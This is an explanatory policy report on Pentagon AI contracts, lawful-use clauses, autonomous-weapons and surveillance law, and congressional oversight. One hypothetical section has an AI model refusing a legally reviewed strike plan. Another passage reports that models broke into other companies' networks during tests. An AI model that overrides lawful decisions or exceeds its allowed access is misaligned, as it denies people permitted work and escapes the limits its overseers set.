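| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes" | Conditional limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance of Americans and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account | Can terminate after a breach, but has no say over operations | Published clauses and company statements |
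| Google | "any lawful government purpose" | The model "should not" serve autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight | Google, which must adjust it when the government asks | No veto over lawful decisions | One unnamed source; an official confirmed the "lawful use" language |
| SpaceX | "all lawful use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| NVIDIA | Unknown | Unknown | The department can alter the model | Unknown | Nature of open-weight models |
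| Reflection | Unknown | None in Beam's license; contract unknown | The department can alter the model | Unknown | Beam's license |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The department's release only |
| Amazon Web Services | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The department's release only |
| Oracle | "lawful use" | None in its release | Unknown | Unknown | Company release |

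The differences in wording could matter in a dispute, because a lawful purpose can be pursued by unlawful means. Catching spies is a lawful purpose, for example, but searching homes without a warrant to do it is usually illegal. OpenAI's clause also covers the method by adding "consistent with applicable law". Google's reported wording does not, though the law binds the department whatever Google signed. "Government purpose" also sounds broader than "operational use", since it could include work the department does for another agency.

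In every version, though, the clause permits whatever the law does not forbid, and the law forbids less than many people assume.

### The law on autonomous weapons

No US statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't ban them either, although news reports often suggest that it does. The main rule is DoD Directive 3000.09, a 2012 department policy last revised in January 2023. It classifies weapons by what the operator does. The examples here come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

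| Category | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Arguably Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar stations since the early 1990s |
| Operator-supervised | Watches the weapon and can stop an attack | Anduril's Altius drones, as the company markets them |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | The same Altius drones, as operators reportedly use them |

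The Altius appears twice because a weapon's category depends on how the military uses it as well as on what its software can do. A change of orders alone could move the drone from one row to another.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. They don't have to control it by hand. A 2018 government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every situation.

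A weapon's category can also change during an attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, the directive doesn't make clear whether it is still attacking the group a person selected or is now selecting its own targets.

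A covered weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the development stage. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". Congress requires the department to report waivers and changes to the directive, but doesn't have to approve either. It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

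For language models on classified networks, the exclusions in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* may matter more than its requirements. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that ranks targets on a screen probably belongs in the last group, in which case the directive would govern a missile but not the target list that led to its launch.

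The directive may change. In May, Michael told a Senate hearing that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, new threats and lessons from Iran, according to a Military Times report relayed in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). On June 5, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The deadline was September 3, and no new version seems to have become public.

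Trump's order does not specify whether the new rules should be looser. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn against a rushed revision that shortens testing or reduces human judgment. The budget partly supports that fear. The administration asked Congress to raise funding for the Pentagon's autonomy working group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, and a department planning to buy so many autonomous systems has a reason to want faster approvals. But it also has a reason to want clearer rules, which the scattered tanks show it needs.

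The law of war applies whatever happens to the directive. Janina Dill, an Oxford specialist in international law, told AP after the Minab strike that an attacker must take all feasible measures to verify a target, even if it mistakenly believes that a school is part of a military base. This duty applies whether a model or an analyst found the target.

### The law on domestic surveillance

Surveillance law has many more rules, but they mostly cover how the government collects information and put much weaker limits on what it does with information it has bought.

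The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of phone location records from a phone company. The government had compelled the companies in that case to hand over the records. The court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a broker, which left room for the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers to approve such purchases.

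The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government normally needs an order from a special court that sits in secret. Under a 2008 amendment, it can collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an order for each person, and it also collects what Americans write to them. FISA mainly covers intercepting communications and similar kinds of collection, so it does little to restrict an agency that buys location records from an app.

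Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection outside FISA, especially abroad. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, noticed that OpenAI's contract relies on this order and concluded that it "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", as Nolan reported, because agencies working abroad also pick up Americans' data incidentally. This somewhat overstates the point, since incidental collection differs from a program aimed at Americans, and OpenAI later added a clause against deliberate tracking. But a president can amend an executive order without Congress, which makes it easier to change than a statute.

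Agencies may still lawfully buy records from data brokers and analyze them with AI, Samir Jain told Nolan. In July, Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires "vast commercial datasets" that include Americans' personal data.

Trump's June memorandum tells agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new limit, and officials can still authorize surveillance that is lawful. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

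### Hard case: purchased location data on Americans

Suppose an analyst at a military command has location records for five million phones in the United States, which the command bought from a broker. The analyst wants a model to find the phones that have been at both a foreign embassy and a weapons plant and, separately, to list the phones that were at a protest outside a military base.

Under **SpaceX's** known terms, the law is the only limit. The embassy search is probably lawful under the department's view of purchased data. The protest search is much harder to defend legally because it singles people out for speech and assembly that the First Amendment protects. But if a government lawyer approved it, no known term in the agreement would stop it.

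**OpenAI's** terms are more restrictive here. The protest search is deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which the March 2 clause prohibits. For intelligence work with private information, the contract also refers to directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which the protest search lacks. The embassy search has one, and the published text supports arguments on both sides. The department could argue that it is looking for foreign agents and that any Americans in the results are incidental. OpenAI could answer that the search monitors five million phones, nearly all of them American.

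**Google's** reported terms don't forbid either search. They include an expectation of "appropriate human oversight and control", which an analyst who reads the results arguably provides. Google could object but has no veto. With an open-weight model from **NVIDIA** or **Reflection**, the command could run both searches without either company knowing, and could retrain the model if it refused.

An analyst with access to several models could also run the protest search on whichever one has the loosest terms. The most permissive contract may therefore set the practical limit for the whole network, however carefully OpenAI drafted its own. Fudan University similarly argues that having several suppliers under the May agreements weakens any one company's power to enforce its usage policy.

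### Hard case: ranked targets and a quick approval

If a model ranks 300 possible targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, the weapons then used against them count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected every target. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision.

OpenAI's weapons clause bars the model from "independently" directing autonomous weapons in some cases, and its clause on high-stakes decisions applies to those a person must approve. Approving a list of targets very quickly would breach neither clause, because a person still approves it. Google's reported wording is more relevant because it covers target selection and provides for "appropriate" human control. An officer who clicks through a list arguably doesn't exercise such control, but the wording states only an expectation. SpaceX's known terms add no restrictions beyond those in the law.

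No known contract requires a minimum review time, a maximum error rate or a record of what the officer saw. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for each decision so that approval doesn't become "a rubber-stamping function". Even at that pace, one officer could approve all 13,000 targets from the first 38 days of the Iran war in about 18 hours. An officer might notice in five seconds that a target was in the wrong country, but would not learn that a building had become a school.

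The duty to take feasible precautions is a stricter limit. If an officer had an hour to check a building and used five seconds, a lawyer could argue that the officer hadn't done what was feasible. If a missile was about to be launched from the site, five seconds might be all anyone had. Unlike a fixed time limit, the law of war accounts for this difference. To apply the law after a mistake, investigators need records of what the model recommended, what data it used, and how long the officer spent checking, because the officer's approval alone doesn't show whether those precautions were taken.

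### Hard case: a lawful order that the model refuses

An officer asks an AI model for a plan to destroy a bridge that supplies an enemy unit and also serves a town. The model declines to help, although a military lawyer has reviewed the strike and considers it lawful.

The department can retrain an open-weight model. It can ask Google to adjust a filter on Gemini, but a refusal that comes from the model's training might last until the next version. What the department could demand of SpaceX is unknown. OpenAI's case is the most contested because the company claims full discretion over its safety stack in a contract that also permits "all lawful purposes".

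The June memorandum strengthens the department's position. In it, the White House told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The quoted words could plausibly apply to the whole list, which would let OpenAI keep refusals that the department knew about and accepted when it installed the model. They could also apply only to changing the system. The ban on blocking use would then have no exception, and officials could object to almost any refusal of a lawful task.

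The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. One refusal over a bridge would be very unlikely to qualify, but a company that kept restoring a block the department had asked it to remove might. OpenAI signed its agreement before the memorandum, and neither side has since published any change to the clause on OpenAI's safety stack.

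In the short term, the refusal would probably delay the strike on the bridge but not prevent it, since the officer can write the plan without AI, as planners always have, or ask another model. Nobody at OpenAI has to take part in the decision. A refusal could do much more harm where there is no time for a second attempt, such as in missile defense, and an unexpected one would be hardest to excuse there.

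### Who decides what is lawful

In daily work, the commander decides whether a use is lawful, usually with advice from a military lawyer. Harder questions go to the department's general counsel, and sometimes to the Justice Department, whose legal opinions other agencies normally follow. All of these people work for the executive branch. No known agreement names an outside arbiter or gives the company a say in what is lawful.

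A company can still disagree, and OpenAI could terminate its agreement if it believed the department had broken the terms. In March, OpenAI announced that the department planned a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials to discuss privacy and new capabilities. The group could help settle misunderstandings early, but OpenAI described it as a forum for dialogue, with no power to rule on a disputed use.

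Courts can overrule the government, but only if somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret program has affected them. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which officials had considered lawful for years. The plaintiffs relied largely on a secret court order, leaked by Edward Snowden two years earlier, to show that the government had collected their records. The June memorandum will not help future plaintiffs much because it creates no right enforceable against the government.

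### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

A clause that permits "lawful" use without giving a date would ordinarily follow the law as it changes. It would permit more if the government loosened a rule and less if Congress passed a ban. The known wording of the Google and SpaceX agreements gives no date.

OpenAI says its contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, but in the published text only the testing requirement is clearly locked in. If the department issued a looser directive, OpenAI could still insist on testing to the 2023 standard, but the contract's restriction on autonomous weapons would probably loosen too.

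The date matters more now than when the companies signed, because Trump ordered the department to review the directive every year. OpenAI's award runs to June 2027, so the rules could change at least once during the contract.

### The case for the clause

Supporters argue mainly from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, the president's officials command the military, and Congress can investigate them, but nobody elects the leaders of an AI company. The White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which supporters say a private usage policy breaks.

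The usual reply is that a seller who limits what it sells isn't commanding anyone, because the military can buy elsewhere. This reply is more convincing when there are more sellers. Anthropic's limits could shape what the military did with AI when Claude was the only frontier model in wide use on classified networks, but one company's limits have much less effect when several developers are available. The department's policy of using many suppliers therefore weakens its argument that every supplier must accept the same clause.

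A company that could switch off a model during a battle would be a serious danger, and the department is right to forbid that. A limit written into a contract before the work starts doesn't switch anything off, and commanders can plan around it. Supporters also argue that a vendor's veto endangers missions because a tool might fail when soldiers need it most, but this conflates the two powers. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic had no way to switch off its model on closed networks.

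Unexpected refusals are a harder case. A model could pass every test and then decline a legitimate request in the middle of an operation, which soldiers would consider a defect whatever the company intended. Testing and a second model reduce this risk, but a lawful-use clause doesn't, because it gives the department grounds to complain without changing how the model behaves.

Another argument for the clause is that it lets Congress set limits for every supplier at once. If Congress banned AI analysis of purchased location data, that use would stop being lawful under all eight agreements, and none of them would need to be renegotiated. If each company set its own limits instead, Americans' protection would depend on which company's model an office used.

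### The case against it

Critics answer that this assumes Congress will act. Law usually lags behind technology, and in April Axios described Congress's progress on military AI as slow. Supporters can reply that slow lawmaking doesn't entitle a company to make the law instead. But a company that declines some work until the law catches up isn't making law for anyone else, and it can drop the limit afterward.

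The law also lags much further behind AI on surveillance than on weapons. The duty to verify a target doesn't depend on the technology, so it applied to language models from the start. Surveillance law mostly regulates how data is collected, but AI has made the later analysis far more revealing. The clause is therefore easier to defend for a targeting tool than for a search of purchased data about Americans.

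Critics also object that secrecy prevents anyone from challenging an abuse. Supporters can point to inspectors general and congressional committees, which may see classified material. These checks are useful, but the people who run them have to know what to ask for. Fudan University notes that even some members of Congress struggle to get complete technical details. Part of the new policy will also be secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex to his memorandum.

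Secrecy also weakens the critics' preferred remedy. Developers can't see how the military uses their models on closed networks, so a contract's prohibitions may go unenforced there. The secrecy objection is a stronger argument for complete logs and independent auditors with clearances than for trusting a company's usage policy.

The remaining objection is that officials can rewrite the policies that define lawful use. Supporters would say that voters elect a new administration partly to change its predecessor's rules. That is reasonable for military doctrine, but less comforting when the rule protects citizens from the government. The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security prohibited agencies from tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, which would have covered the protest search. Trump's memorandum rescinded the presidential memorandum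 behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance". The Constitution still protects protesters, but the specific ban on using AI this way is gone. If a contract had fixed the ban as of a given date, it would have survived, though only until the contract ended.

### New rules in Congress, Geneva and Shenzhen

Putting the directive into law would make it harder to rewrite. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense policy bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help investigators in the case of the 300 ranked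 targets, if the final law covered planning software as well as weapons.

The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a database of failures and near misses. But the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses". It gave much of the work of checking these weapons to the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. On domestic surveillance, where the law is weakest, the draft is less specific than several rival bills from Democratic senators.

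Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. A binding treaty that the United States joined could narrow what counts as lawful under all of the May agreements, while a voluntary declaration would leave the clause as it is. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there.

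The United States and China may also have reached an understanding on military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement from the talks included this. China's account, relayed by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The understanding would rule out weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows if Bessent meant that a person must approve each attack, but it would rule out almost nothing if activating a weapon counts as involvement.

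## What Congress and the public have been told

The department has kept most of the agreements' wording secret. Senators wrote to the department and the companies to ask for it, and some drafted bills that would limit military AI regardless of what the contracts allow. A news outlet sued for the contracts and has published more of their text than the senators are known to have obtained through their letters.

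### Senator Warren's letters to Hegseth

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on March 23, almost three weeks after he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. She argued that any standard allowing all lawful uses would leave room for serious violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians.

On July 6, Warren wrote again, this time about the May agreements. She complained that despite earlier requests, the department had disclosed only that the contracts allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She sent ten questions and asked for answers by July 20, unclassified where practicable.

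She asked mainly for the full terms of all eight agreements, the reasons for any differences between them, and any changes proposed during the negotiations. The proposed changes could be as informative as the final contracts, because they would show which limits the companies asked for and which the department refused.

Warren also asked whether the department had offered any of the eight companies terms it did not offer Anthropic in February. OpenAI's March 2 clause on purchased data looks like such a term. If the department confirmed this, it would be harder to believe that it found the limits themselves unacceptable. But officials may have become more flexible after the talks with Anthropic failed.

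Warren also asked about the department's work in practice, including whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, with which tools, and how it checks the results. She asked whether it analyzes bulk data on Americans, and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. The contracts alone probably wouldn't answer these questions, since a contract can permit a use that never happens.

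No reply from the department seems to be public. It may have replied privately, but Warren's complaint in July suggests that her March letter produced little. A single senator can't compel an answer, and the Republicans who control the committees with subpoena power have shown little interest in demanding these contracts.

The department has given Congress some information, through Hegseth's testimony in April and a written statement in May from Cameron Stanley to a House subcommittee that described several AI projects. Warren's complaint concerned contract terms, testing and safeguards, which are harder to judge from a list of projects.

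### Questions for the companies

On March 25, Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. Warner's office published the nine questions, which the companies were to answer by April 3. The senators asked which models the military had, and whether anyone had trained or tested them for bulk surveillance or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. They also asked whether the contracts required a person to supervise autonomous attacks.

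The senators' most practical question was whether the companies had a way for engineers with security clearances to alert company leaders to misuse. An engineer who sees misuse on a secret network generally can't describe it to an executive who has no clearance. OpenAI in particular needs a good answer because it counts its cleared engineers among its safeguards, and they are a weak check on the officials running an operation if they can report problems only to those officials. The senators also asked whether any contract limited what a company could tell Congress.

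In their letter to Amazon, the senators wrote that the company had "reportedly agreed in principle" to supply a model, or help deploy one, under an "any lawful use" standard. This is one of the few hints about Amazon's terms, but it is weak evidence because the senators sent the same sentence to OpenAI and xAI.

No answers from the companies seem to be public either. The senators accepted that "ultimate responsibility" for binding rules lies with Congress and defended company limits as a reasonable measure until Congress acts.

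### Why the bills had stalled by April

By late April, Congress was still far from passing any such rules. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, told Axios that congressional attention had not kept pace with the growing ties between AI developers and the military, though he had noticed more interest in recent weeks. Lawmakers also had a practical reason to wait for the annual defense authorization bill, which the armed services committees were due to draft that summer. Congress passes that bill every year, whereas a separate bill from the minority party rarely gets a vote.

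Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June, ahead of the committee's work, according to Just Security. The proposals from Democrats overlap:

- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would keep AI out of nuclear launches and out of the department's surveillance of Americans at home, and would rule out most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.
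- Adam Schiff's would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* reports that it would also require detailed records of how targets were selected and protect whistleblowers.
- Elissa Slotkin's would ban AI from three military uses, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons, according to Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

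Gillibrand's surveillance ban would probably change the May agreements the most, because current law lets agencies buy and analyze Americans' data. Schiff's whistleblower protections could help the engineer with a security clearance, if they cover contractors' staff.

Supporters of such bills cite a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". The poll doesn't tell us much about the dispute, because the Pentagon also says that humans make the final decisions. The disagreement is over how much human judgment is enough and who can enforce it.

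### The defense authorization bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. The draft's AI rules largely follow a bill that senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced two days earlier, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, according to the Arms Control Association. Limits on autonomous weapons therefore have at least some support in both parties.

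The draft would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge of a weapon, and that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. "Ultimate human responsibility" makes it clear who answers for a mistake, but a commander can be responsible for a strike without having checked the target. The draft leaves out a ban that Gillibrand wanted on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

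The bill would also cover some software that the directive probably leaves out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, pointed to the AI tools used to plan strikes in Iran and said the department would now need "some kind of governance around those too". This may be the most relevant part of the bill for language models, which are more likely to help plan an attack than to steer a missile.

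The House draft was weaker on these points. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft updated the department's policies on autonomous weapons and sped up the deployment of AI, but did not strengthen human oversight. The House passed its version 216 to 212, mainly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

The Senate voted 50 to 46 to bring the bill to the floor, short of the 60 votes needed. Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran war budget topline* (2026) attributes the Democrats' opposition to the war in Iran and the growth in defense spending. The Democrats blocked a bill with AI limits that their own senior members had written, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Reed said that Congress could revive the bill quickly if the two sides agreed on the budget.

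In September, the government watchdog group POGO (2026) explained that negotiators from the two chambers could still write a final defense authorization bill from the House version and the Senate committee's draft. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing those two texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put strong AI limits in the bill. In November, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defense spending bill, still referred to the authorization by its Senate bill number.

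No final text seems to have become public by early December. The Senate's AI rules are therefore still proposals, and negotiators could weaken or drop them to reach a deal with the House.

Congress already has some rights to information under the previous year's defense act. According to Lawfare, one section gives it more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis. Another requires each intelligence agency to track how effective and safe its AI is. The act also set up a steering committee on AI, but without its own staff or budget. The Institute for Law & AI worried that the committee's senior members would delegate the work to people with less authority and put off the harder policy questions.

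These measures could reveal a good deal about weapons and testing. But no provision reported so far, in existing law or the new bills, would clearly require the department to give Congress the text of the May agreements.

### What the July 2025 contracts require

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Unlike a senator's letter, a request under the act can be enforced in court. The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the four companies' July 2025 awards and later amendments.

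All four contracts have an "information sharing" provision that works in both directions:

| The department may give the companies | The companies give the department |
|---|---|
| Data for testing models on military tasks | Access to their best models |
| Briefings on missions and threats | Briefings on how their models perform |
| Its plans for adopting AI | Feedback on those plans |
| | Projections of how frontier AI will develop |

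Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an imagined crisis. Google was also to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified sessions, and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

This exchange is useful because developers need to understand military work to build good tools for it, and officials need to know what the next models can do to plan well. But a company that sees the department's plans early, and is paid to comment on them, can also steer them toward products it intends to sell. These contracts gave competitors outside the program no such opportunity.

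Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, thought the papers cast doubt on the companies' red lines, because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". The phrase is too broad to prove this. It can include an unarmed supply truck, and the contracts list autonomous systems only as one example of an area where the companies and the department would refine models. The papers are better evidence for her other point, that the companies work much more closely with the military than their public announcements suggested.

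### Should companies forecast their own risks?

The contracts also commit the companies to "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with future models. The stated reason is that the companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, rejected that reasoning. In her view, the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasized risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. A warning that rivals are catching up is also a reason to buy more AI. She wanted independent experts to assess the risks, and called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies decide questions of life and death.

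Khlaaf also cited disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. The break-ins show that the developers did not control their own tests, which is a good reason to doubt their judgment. But the public learned of the break-ins because the companies disclosed them, and an outside assessor without access to the tests might have missed them.

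The case for using the companies' expertise is strongest for models that don't exist yet. Only the developer knows what it is training and what early versions can do, so an independent forecaster would need its cooperation. Under the contracts, the companies provide forecasts and the department decides how much risk is acceptable. That division is less reassuring if the department has nobody able to challenge a forecast, which its recent cuts to operational testing make more likely. The department could reasonably keep the companies' forecasts but have independent testers check them against what each new model does.

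### What the government still withholds

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as reasons for its redactions. The redactions hide the work that later amendments added, so the public can see that the projects grew but not what the companies agreed to build.

| Contract papers | What is public |
|---|---|
| July 2025 awards to all four companies | Text with redactions |
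| OpenAI's amendment on "minimal refusal rates" | A version that the government now says was not final |
| OpenAI's classified-network amendment of February 27 | Text, with the section on system oversight fully redacted |
| Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts | Nothing as of September |
| May agreements with NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | No contract text |

In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network papers and, as Biddle reported, for the correct version of the "minimal refusal rates" document.

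Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A description of a new intelligence tool could help an adversary avoid it, and a company's technical methods may be worth protecting from competitors. It is harder to see why the limits on use must be secret. OpenAI published its clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons in February and March, and the department has not publicly claimed that publishing them harmed national security.
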